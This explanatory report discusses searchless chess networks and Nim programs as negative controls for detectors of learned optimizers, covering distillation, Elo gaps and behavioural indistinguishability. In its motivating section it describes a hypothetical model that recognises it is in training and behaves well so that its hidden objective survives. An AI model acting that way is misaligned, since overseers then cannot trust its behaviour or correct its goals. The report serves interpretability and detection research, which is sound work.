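# Networks that match a planner without searching, as negative controls for optimizer detectors

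## What is an optimizer detector, and why does it need a negative control?

A conventional chess engine examines thousands of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move whose continuations come out best. A trained neural network can instead evaluate the current position once and output a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network on evaluations from the engine Stockfish 16. Without searching during play, the network reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

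Researchers have begun to build tools to detect search or planning inside neural networks, mostly because of an AI safety concern discussed below. Suppose a chess engine and a network of this kind choose the same moves on a large set of positions. A detector should give a positive result on the engine, but it should give one on the network only if the network's activations carry out something like the engine's search. If it gives a positive result on both regardless of what the activations do, it is only detecting good play, which is already visible from the moves.

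### Search and its imitation

Search here means generating several candidate actions or sequences of actions, evaluating them, and choosing one based on the evaluations. Minimax is the textbook example in two-player games. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, then scores the final position of each sequence. It works backwards from these scores, taking the worst score for itself at each of the opponent's turns and the best at each of its own. It then plays the first move with the best resulting score.

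Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of positions step by step and spends most of its effort on promising moves, so it explores some lines more deeply than others. In Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, a neural network with two outputs guides this growth. The policy network (or policy head) gives a probability for each legal move, and the value network (or value head) predicts the result of the game from a given position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that moves with a higher probability or a better predicted result receive more visits, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

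The search in such an engine is done by human-written code that calls the network repeatedly. This is outer search. Inner search would be carried out by the network's activations during a single forward pass, or one run from input to output. Look-ahead is weaker than search because it requires only that a network represent a future move or state and use it to choose the present move. It can therefore involve a single line of play, whereas search must compare at least two. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, reported look-ahead in Leela's policy network but noted that they had not tested whether the network compares lines.

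A network can keep up with a search program without searching if it is trained on the results of searches done beforehand. Leela's developers train the policy head to reproduce the share of visits that tree search gave each move, and Ruoss and colleagues trained their network to predict Stockfish's scores. Training one network to reproduce another system's outputs is called distillation. The result is an amortized version of the search, in which the computation is done in advance and each new position requires only an evaluation of the learned function. The term "amortized" comes from Bayesian statistics. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, contrasts amortized optimization with direct optimization, which works out an answer afresh for each new problem. Tree search is the standard example of direct optimization. It can go deeper given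 more time, while a single pass through a trained network takes the same amount of computation and returns the same answer however much time is available. Many strong systems are hybrids that use amortized guesses to decide where a direct search starts.

### Why anyone wants to find a learned optimizer

The worry behind optimizer detectors goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. If training produces a network that does this, it is a learned optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer", a term the paper introduced. A chess engine with hand-written tree search is an optimizer, but not a learned one.

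The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no algorithm. A person did the optimizing earlier, by searching through possible designs. Under this definition, a network could play excellent chess without being an optimizer.

The difference matters even if the moves are equally good, because a learned optimizer has an objective of its own that nobody wrote down. Training only selects for networks that do well on the training cases. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may steer skilfully to a red object instead of the door. *Deep Learning for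 Physicists* (2026) restates this worry and extends it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word. It also covers the worst case, a model that understands it is in training and behaves well so that training doesn't change its objective. Good behaviour during training would then be poor evidence about the objective, which is why people want to look inside the model.

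Theory does not settle which networks contain such a thing. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let P be the total optimization power that training can spend, N the number of different situations the network must handle, x the optimization power the network applies by itself in each situation, and f(x) the cost to training of finding a network that can do so. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

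As N grows, training must divide its direct tuning among more cases, but x is not divided, so training increasingly favours networks that do their own search. Chess has an enormous number of positions, and the paper says that a plain value-learning network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play it well.

The model assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, which looks too strong for chess, where the same tactical patterns turn up in countless positions. The same authors also expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics computed during training over search, and the Conjecture essay argues that a powerful search is awkward to build in a forward pass of fixed length with no loops or branching. So whether a particular strong network searches is an empirical question, and answering it requires a way to detect search.

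### Detectors and their controls

Here, an optimizer detector is any behavioural or internal test whose positive result people read as evidence of a learned optimizer. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used several tests that could serve as detectors. When they gave the network six extra steps of computation before its first move, it solved an additional 4.7% of levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They also trained probes, small models that extract a chosen quantity from a network's activations, to predict where the boxes would go. When they edited the activations so that a probe predicted a different move, the network's actions often changed to match. They took this as conclusive evidence that the network represents a plan and acts on it. They thought the evidence strongly suggested that the network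 also searches, but they could not rule out heuristics spanning several steps.

A false positive is a positive result on a system that lacks the property. How much do false positives matter? Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give the general answer, which is Bayes's theorem. The weight of a positive result is the ratio

Pr(positive | property present) / Pr(positive | property absent).

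Detector research mostly focuses on showing that the tool works on a network that seems to plan, which addresses only the numerator of the ratio. But if the tool gives positive results almost as often when the property is absent, the ratio is close to 1, and a positive result is weak evidence however many times the tool has succeeded. Researchers need a negative control to measure that second rate, which is the denominator.

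A negative control is a case known to lack the property being tested for, so a sound detector should give a negative result on it. A positive control is a case known to have the property, so the result should be positive. Laboratory biologists routinely run both. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a screen for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer. Some wells on the plate receive an antibiotic known to stop biofilm completely, and others receive no compound. If biofilm grows in the antibiotic wells, or fails to grow in the wells without a compound, something is wrong with the assay and the results for the new compounds are suspect.

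A negative control for an optimizer detector is harder to choose than a positive control, which could be a network with search built into it. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers made tree search part of its computation.

### Why an untrained network is a weak control

The easiest negative control to make is a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as the real one but almost certainly contains no search. The idea has a famous precedent in brain imaging, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes as its starting point. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

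Some tools for studying neural networks fail this sort of test too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports one experiment in which automated scores for how interpretable a network's features are could not separate the trained language model Pythia-410m from a randomized version. The look-ahead result in chess does much better on this test. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the player's move after next in puzzles that Leela solves. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% for probes on a randomly initialized copy, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

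However, a random network differs from a planner in both mechanism and skill, since it does no search and knows nothing about chess. Either difference could explain why the tool detects nothing in it. The probe may succeed on Leela because Leela calculates ahead, or because any network that plays good chess stores patterns from which the later move is easy to predict.

*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), a guidance paper for epidemiologists, sets out two conditions from earlier work. The control must lack the causal link under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could produce a false association. A variable that meets only the first condition does not count as a negative control for detecting bias. Researchers often neglect the second. In a review cited in the paper, only 4.3% of 184 papers explained why they assumed shared bias. For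 a detector of search, the main source of bias is skill and what comes with it, such as an orderly internal picture of the board and knowledge of which moves tend to be good. A random network has none of these, so it fails the second condition.

A hypothetical detector fires on 95% of networks that search, 1% of untrained networks, and 90% of skilled networks that do not search. With untrained networks as the negative control, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises confidence that a network searches from 50% to 99%. With skilled networks that do not search as the control, the ratio is about 1.06 and confidence rises from 50% to only 51%. The second calculation is the relevant one when the network under study already plays well.

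Another option is to keep the network and change its input. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict later words from a language model's activations, with general text as the negative control. On general text, the probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone did. This control uses a competent network, but general text may differ from the test material in how predictable the later words are, as well as in whether the model plans them.

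Chess offers a matched imitator, which is a negative control whose outputs agree with the planner's on a stated set of inputs. Skill is the same for both on those inputs, so it cannot explain a difference in the detector's results. The difficulty is that the control must be *known* to lack search.

### Three meanings of "searchless"

Calling a chess network searchless doesn't necessarily provide that knowledge, because the word can mean that no search program runs at play time, that no search takes place within the forward pass, or that no search went into the training data.

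Outer search is easy to check for because it is visible in the code. Leela's policy network has none when used alone, and Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as using no explicit search. However, their strongest version scores each legal move in turn and plays the highest-scoring one, which on a strict reading is a search one move deep. A policy network that outputs all its move probabilities at once avoids this problem.

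Nobody can check for inner search by reading the code, because it depends on what the trained weights compute. Ruoss and colleagues note that transformers may learn to unroll an iterative computation across their layers. Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' network resembles Leela's in architecture and strength, so it may also have learned internal look-ahead or search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, presents evidence that Leela's policy network considers several possible move sequences, not just one. A lookup table would be a safe negative control, since Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which stores the answer to every input separately can never be a learned optimizer, but chess has far too many positions for one.

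Search helped produce the training data for both chess networks, Stockfish's search in one case and Leela's own tree search in the other. Training on human games would remove the engine, but human players calculate variations too. Even data produced without any search would not guarantee a network that doesn't search. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error, with no planner supplying examples, and it is among the better candidates for internal search.

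For most published networks called searchless, we know only that no outer search runs at play time, so this report uses "searchless network" in that sense. Such a network may still search internally, which means a detector that fires on the chess transformer has not necessarily produced a false positive.

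## How are such networks made, and how closely do they match the planner?

Strong searchless chess networks learn either from an engine's scores, like the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, or from the visit counts of a tree search, like Leela's. Both kinds play very well, but neither has matched the search that produced its training data.

### From engine scores to training labels

Ruoss and colleagues released their dataset, ChessBench, along with their code and trained weights. They started from 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess in February 2023 and extracted about 530 million distinct positions. They then ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which would take about 24 years if the runs were done one after another. This produced 15.3 billion scores, or about 29 per position. Each score is an action-value, an estimate of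 how well the player stands after making that move.

Stockfish gives its scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted them to win percentages with a standard formula from Lichess:

win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An even position gives 50%. For a one-pawn advantage (+100 centipawns), the exponential is about 0.692, and 100 / 1.692 is 59.1%. The curve flattens for large advantages, so +500 gives about 86% and +1,000 about 97.5%. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of centipawns, and the researchers recorded all of these cases as 100%.

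They then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide, so the network picks one of 128 classes instead of predicting a number. The +100 score, at about 59.1%, falls in the 76th bin, which runs from 58.6% to 59.4%.

An ordinary classification label would put all its weight on the 76th bin, and a guess of the 77th would count as just as wrong as a guess of the 1st. To avoid this, they spread each label over neighbouring bins with a bell curve centred on the true value. Its standard deviation is three quarters of a bin. In the example, about 49% of the weight stays in the 76th bin, 28% goes to the 77th, 18% to the 75th, and the rest to bins just beyond. (The paper also gives the standard deviation as roughly 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its own formula gives about 0.006 for 128 bins.)

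The network receives a position s and a move a, and outputs a probability P(z | s, a) for each bin z. If q(z) is the weight that the label puts on bin z, the loss for one example is

loss = −Σ q(z) log P(z | s, a),

summed over the 128 bins. It is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the label's weights.

The largest network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Its input is a 77-character string followed by one token for the move. The string lists the contents of the 64 squares, the side to move, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. Training took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 2.67 passes through the data.

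Memorization cannot explain much of what the network does, because only 1.33% of the starting positions in the 10,000 test puzzles also appear in the training data. For positions from ordinary test games, the overlap was 14.7%, consisting mostly of opening positions.

### Three policies and what they cost

A network that predicts action-values still needs a rule for choosing a move. For each legal move, Ruoss and colleagues average the win-percentage bins, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and then play the move with the highest average. This takes one run of the network per legal move, or around 30 runs for a typical position.

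They also trained two alternatives. A state-value network receives only a position and predicts its win percentage. To choose a move, the surrounding program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest predicted win percentage. This again takes about 30 runs. The program also does a little of the planner's work by computing the position after each move, whereas an action-value network has to work out the effect of a move by itself.

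The other alternative is behavioural cloning, where the network learns to predict Stockfish's best move directly. It outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves the notation allows, and the program plays the most probable legal one. This is the only policy that picks a move in a single forward pass, without a one-move search.

Cloning would make a clean control, but it also gave the weakest play. The comparison below used networks of 9 million parameters. Elo ratings are relative to the cloning network, with training sets matched either by number of games or by number of labels.

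| Prediction target | Network runs per move | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action-value | about 30 | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | about 30 | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

Action-values did better than state-values mostly because they supplied more data, since each position yields about 29 action-values but only one state-value. When each was trained on 40 million labels, the two performed about the same, but cloning was still about 250 points behind. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because a best-move label discards everything Stockfish computed about the other moves. They think training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

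They also varied the number of layers while holding the number of parameters fixed. If a transformer unrolls a search across its layers, a deeper one has room for more steps. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, though the dip at 4 layers suggests that something else affected these runs too. Depth also helps networks on many tasks that involve no search, so this is weak evidence about what the layers compute.

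Better labels made little difference to the small network. When Stockfish had ten times as long per move to produce them, the network's puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. At that size, accuracy seems to be limited by what the network can learn rather than by the quality of the labels.

### The gap to Stockfish

Elo ratings measure playing strength. A player rated D points below its opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. The players included their own networks, Stockfish, Leela, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose method Leela copies. They tested Leela and AlphaZero with tree search and with each network output used alone.

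| Player | Outer search | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s per position | yes | 2935 | 100.0% |
| Leela, policy network | no | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | no | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
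| AlphaZero, policy network | no | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | no | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |

The version of Stockfish that labelled the data, which gets 50 milliseconds per legal move, is rated 412 Elo points above the transformer. This gap gives the transformer an expected score of about 8.5% against it. That is a good result for a system that does no outer search, but the transformer does not closely match Stockfish's strength.

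The version of Stockfish used for labelling is also handicapped, because it can't concentrate its time on the moves that look important. When Stockfish can do this, with about the same total time, it gains another 224 points, and the transformer's expected score falls to about 2.5%. How closely the transformer matches the planner therefore depends on which version of Stockfish it is compared with.

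A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution. The transformer failed on about 460 of the 10,000 puzzles and Stockfish on about 20, although their scores of 95.4% and 99.8% look close. Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to strength. The transformer solved almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with tree search, but its rating is 171 points lower.

The most important measure of a matched imitator is how often it chooses the same move as the planner. The small action-value network chose Stockfish's best move in 63% of test positions. Many of its choices in the other 37% may not be mistakes, since a position often has several moves of nearly equal value. Its ranking of all the legal moves agreed only loosely with Stockfish's, with a rank correlation of about 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. So even in positions where the network and the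 engine agree on the best move, they may still disagree a lot about how to rank the others.

### Why the same agent is rated 2895 against people

The transformer reached a Lichess rating of 2299 in fast games against other programs and 2895 over 174 games against only people. The researchers used the lower rating to set the rating scale for their tournament.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may no longer be on the same scale. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than people do. The researchers did not try to determine how much each contributes.

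The claim that the network plays at grandmaster level is based on the higher figure. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) object to "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* and write "master" instead. They point out that online ratings are well above in-person ratings for the same playing strength, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls needed to settle the claim. The only record they found outside online blitz was a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. Their objection seems right. The 2895 rating shows that the agent beats strong people at fast chess, but the tournament against engines is the better measure for comparing a network with a planner.

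### Repetition, dithering and tactical slips

Some of the network's failures come from how Ruoss and colleagues set up its inputs and labels. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the input contains only the current position, so the network cannot detect an upcoming repetition. As a workaround, the program that ran the network checked whether a move would make a position occur a third time and, if so, set that move's predicted win percentage to 50%. This accounts for an immediate draw but does not help the network avoid one several moves ahead.

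The network also plays indecisively when it is winning easily. Every forced mate is labeled 100%, whether it takes three moves or thirty, and any advantage of more than about 13 pawns falls in the same top bin, which begins at 99.2%. When several moves tie for the top, the network may switch from one winning plan to another on the next move and give the opponent chances to escape. In one game it passed over a mate in three and chose a move that led to mate in five.

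The agent that earned the Lichess ratings used outer search in positions that were already won, which matters when choosing a negative control. If the five best moves all had predicted scores above 99%, the agent ran Stockfish, and if Stockfish's scores confirmed the prediction, it played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The bare network doesn't use outer search, and it probably converts such positions less reliably.

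The tactical mistakes have no such simple cause. The researchers asked players of National Master strength and above to study the agent's games. They found that it played aggressively and sacrificed often, sometimes unsoundly, and that most of its losses against programs came from one tactical blunder per game. In one loss, it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance. In another game, it made a capture that Stockfish scored as bad, while rating its own position as better. One move later, its evaluation reversed to match Stockfish's. A search would normally have examined that later position before choosing the capture.

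### Leela's networks: learning from visit counts

Leela's training does not need another engine. The program plays games against itself, using its current network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search. At each step down the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q is the average predicted result for the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N(s, a) is the number of visits it has had, N(s) is the total over all moves, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move collects visits. A plausible move therefore keeps getting some attention even when another looks better, and the final visit counts are usually spread over several reasonable moves.

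If a search of 600 visits gives 420 to one move, 120 to another and 60 to a third, the policy network's training target is 70%, 20% and 10%. A behavioural cloning label would put 100% on the first move. A better network strengthens the search, which then produces better targets.

This is close to the experiment that Ruoss and colleagues suggested but did not run, since the network learns from a full distribution and still picks its move in one pass. In their tournament, Leela's policy network scored 2292 with one run per move, about the same as the transformer's 2299 with about 30 runs per move. The comparison is imperfect because Leela's networks also receive the history of the game, and their training data and design differ. But it suggests that single-pass play is weak in the cloning experiment because of the labels, not because one pass is insufficient.

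Leela also allows a cleaner comparison between planner and imitator, because the same weights can play with and without tree search. Searching with 400 simulations per move raises the rating from 2292 to 2858, so the policy network's expected score against its own search is about 3.7%, worse than the transformer's score against its Stockfish labeller. The network's architecture is unclear, because Ruoss and colleagues call it T82 and describe it as convolutional, while Miłosz and colleagues list a transformer called T82 with the same width and depth. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied look-ahead in that transformer.

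Leela's newer networks are stronger. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, introduced Chessformer, a design that gives each of the 64 squares its own token and lets the network learn how squares relate. Nearby words tend to matter most in an ordinary language model, but a bishop's best move can depend on a square at the far end of its diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers trained a network of 243 million parameters on 500 million games of self-play. It reached a rating of 2347 with a single run per move, and 2385 when it evaluated the position after each legal move and chose the best.

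*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design further with a component that adapts these relations to the position on the board. The training data came from an April 2024 run of Leela in which a network of about 100 million parameters guided a search of 600 positions per move. Training on these records distilled the search-assisted play into a new network of 191 million parameters. The new network scored 2374 with one run per move and 2466 with one run per legal move, on a scale that again puts the Stockfish-trained transformer at 2299. The single-run version uses about one fifty-sixth of the transformer's computation per move.

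In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether the games came from a convolutional network or another Chessformer. They concluded that the strength of the search matters far more than the type of network it uses. This suggests that networks of different designs can learn to imitate the same planner about equally well, which is useful for building controls.

The planner is still useful even though the networks that imitate it have improved. When Monroe and colleagues put their network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained between 105 and 112 Elo points over a version with an older convolutional network. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, quote April 2026 ratings of 3652 for the full Stockfish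 engine and 3444 for the full Leela engine. These ratings come from a different list than the 2374 figure, so subtracting 2374 from them would not give the size of the gap.

Search also helps language models play chess. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a model on board games and let it either guide a Monte Carlo tree search or write out a search tree as text before answering. Both methods made it substantially stronger. Writing out a search tree takes many forward passes, so it is not evidence that the model searches within a single pass.

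### Solving more puzzles without playing better

In August 2026, Miłosz and colleagues tested whether the released Chessformer network, which plays without searching, could improve if it stopped imitating a search. They argue that imitation has two drawbacks: visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that will not search afterwards, and the training games contain the positions that a searching player reaches, which differ from those that a weaker, searchless player reaches.

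Their remedy was to let the network play itself without any search and learn from the results. Let v(s) be the network's predicted score for the side to move, between 0 for a loss and 1 for a win. If a move leads from position s to position s′, where the opponent is to move, the training signal is

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s).

A positive value means the position turned out better than predicted, so training makes the move more likely. Used alone, this training narrowed the network's play until one sequence of four half-moves from the starting position carried 99.9% of the probability. The researchers therefore added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising.

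After 2,000 training steps on about two million positions, this version solved 94.7% of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9%, and gained 16.6 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8.3. That would put its single-run rating near 2390. The gain is small, and part of it is probably luck, because this was the best of many configurations, each trained only once.

One of the other versions used a different penalty, which simply encourages variety among moves. It solved 94.9% of the puzzles, the most of any self-play version, but gained no strength. The researchers also trained a copy of the original network directly on puzzle solutions, leaving out all the test puzzles. It solved 96.8%, and its accuracy on puzzles rated 2400 or higher rose from 60% to 68%, but it lost 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

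So a network can become more like the planner on puzzles while becoming less like it in whole games. Much interpretability work on chess matches a control to a planner on puzzles alone, which does not show that the two match elsewhere.

In the same study, the original network found 99.9% of forced mates in one move, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. When it chose a wrong move in a puzzle, it ranked the right one second 71% of the time. The self-play training mostly fixed these near misses. It fixed none of the 390 positions where the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%.

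### Unfamiliar positions

All of these scores come from positions that resemble the training data. Stockfish's search works in much the same way on strange positions as on ordinary ones, so a network may well match Stockfish less closely on positions for which the network has had no relevant training.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, looked for such a gap. They removed from ChessBench every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. They trained a behavioural cloning network of about 270 million parameters on the remaining positions, and tested it on the kinds they had removed and on stranger ones. Unlike most chess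 programs, theirs did not filter out illegal moves.

The network had learned the rules well. Its moves were always legal on ordinary test positions, and 97% were legal on positions of the kinds removed from its training data. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal. In the puzzles with unusual sets of pieces, its only illegal moves were four that moved a pinned piece, exposing its own king to attack.

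Its choice of moves held up less well. On ordinary test positions, it picked Stockfish's best move 56% of the time, about as often as the much smaller cloning network of Ruoss and colleagues. The rate fell to about 30% on positions with unusual pieces and to 2% on boards full of knights. Part of the drop may come from positions with several good moves, where a network can miss Stockfish's choice and still play well. On puzzles, which usually have only one good move, the rate was 70.5% with ordinary pieces and 68% with unusual ones.

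Testing the network on whole games avoids this problem. Mészáros and colleagues entered it in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, it finished 115 Elo points above Stockfish at skill level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, it finished 124 points below Stockfish at the same level. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, though it won 107 of its 500 games.

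This network plays much worse than the one that made ChessBench known. Its Lichess rating is only about 1550 in very fast games, so stronger networks may not fail in the same way. However, Ruoss and colleagues saw a similar drop in their smallest transformer, whose rating against programs fell from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

However, the network of Mészáros and colleagues did about equally well in both games against the mix of people and programs on Lichess, with ratings of 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human players also depend on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so shuffling the pieces handicaps both sides.

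## Why can behaviour alone not tell a planner from its imitator?

The chess networks described so far play worse than the planners they learned from, so a tester with enough games can tell the two apart. But in a small enough game, an imitator can match its planner exactly, and its moves then give no evidence of how it chose them.

### Three ways to win at Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object overall wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the first player has 12 possible moves. The only one that wins against perfect play is taking two objects from the pile of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

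A minimax program finds this move by searching every line of play until the piles are empty. This start allows 431,128 different games, but many pass through the same positions. The first pile can hold 0 to 3 objects, the second 0 to 4 and the third 0 to 5, so there are only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions. A program that stores its earlier results works out each position just once.

A second program looks up its move in a table that covers every position except the empty one. For piles of 3, 4 and 5, the entry is "reduce the first pile to 1". Whoever made the table may have run minimax to fill it in, but the program never compares moves.

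A third program uses the exclusive-or rule. It writes the pile sizes in binary and marks each column 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise.

| Pile size | Fours | Twos | Ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the result is all zeros, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the program finds the leftmost 1 in the result, picks the first pile with a 1 in that column, and flips that pile's digits wherever the result has a 1. Here only the pile of 3 has a 1 in the twos column, and flipping that digit turns 011 into 001, which leaves a pile of 1.

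Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that this always works. The flip makes every column even. The opponent's next move must change at least one digit of one pile, which makes some column odd again. The empty position has only even columns, so the player who keeps making every column even takes the last object.

Some positions have several winning moves. With piles of 1, 1 and 1, for example, all three moves win. In 17 other positions, every move loses. If all three programs break ties by choosing the earliest pile and then the smallest number of objects, they will make the same move in all 119 positions, although only the minimax program searches. Timing the programs might reveal which one searches, but the other two could wait before answering.

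A test based only on the moves must therefore give the same result for all three programs. The moves are equally probable whether or not the program searches, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a tester who starts out 50% confident that the program searches is still 50% confident after seeing its moves in every position.

### Lookup tables and unfolded networks

Philosophers faced this problem in debates about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out in 1956 that a machine with a huge table of conversations could pass. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known version of the objection.

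Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one side always replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin the same way as the current one, picks one at random, and types the next sentence from it. It looks through the list but never compares replies by how they would turn out. Block says the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and any wit in its answers belongs to the programmers.

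He also gives the example of Jones, who seems brilliant when he plays chess against two grandmasters at once but is only relaying each one's moves to the other. Jones needs the grandmasters to be present, whereas the conversation machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. In this respect the machine is closer to a distilled chess network, whose teacher searched before the game.

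Block's conclusion about intelligence is controversial. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. Whether a program searches is easier to settle, because search is defined as a process. A program that reads its moves from a table does not search, whether or not it is intelligent.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, made a related argument about how networks are wired. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into the same units at every step, while a feed-forward network passes them in one direction only. For any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps, there is a feed-forward network that produces the same output. It contains one copy of the original units for the starting state and one for each step, with each copy connected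 to the next in the way the original units connect to one another. A recurrent network of 100 units that runs for 20 steps becomes a feed-forward network of 2,100 units.

Doerig and colleagues criticized theories that attribute consciousness to systems with feedback but not to feed-forward ones. They concluded that such theories are either false or untestable, because no behavioural experiment can distinguish a system with feedback from its feed-forward twin. They argued that internal measurements cannot settle the matter either, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is itself what needs explaining. Critics dispute this premise, but it does not apply to search anyway, because whether a network searches depends by definition on what it computes. Researchers can therefore use internal measurements to test for search.

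An unfolded twin would also make a poor negative control for search, because if the recurrent network compares several lines of play over 20 steps, its twin makes the same comparison over 20 layers. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about theories that define consciousness by function, since a function such as broadcasting information throughout a system survives unfolding. The unfolding argument therefore shows that one cannot tell from behaviour whether a network has loops. Showing that one cannot tell whether it searches requires an imitator that works differently from the planner, like the Nim table or the exclusive-or rule.

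### What an experiment can certify

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out which claims about a mechanism a finite experiment can establish, and what resources that takes. They describe a mechanism, θ, by the system's probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A claim states that some quantity F(θ) exceeds a threshold c. An experiment consists of permitted actions, each of which sets part of the system, lets the system run, and records certain variables. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert the claim. Its error level, α, is the highest probability of asserting the claim when it is false.

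Whether a certificate can succeed depends on the information distance

D*(θ) = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(P(a, θ) ‖ P(a, θ′)),

summed over the permitted actions a. Here θ′ stands for any mechanism that would make the claim false, w(a) is the share of trials spent on action a, and P(a, θ) is the distribution of results from that action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much a single result raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of θ over θ′, on average, when θ is the true mechanism. The minimum picks out the false mechanism that is hardest to tell from the true one, and the maximum picks the best way of dividing the trials.

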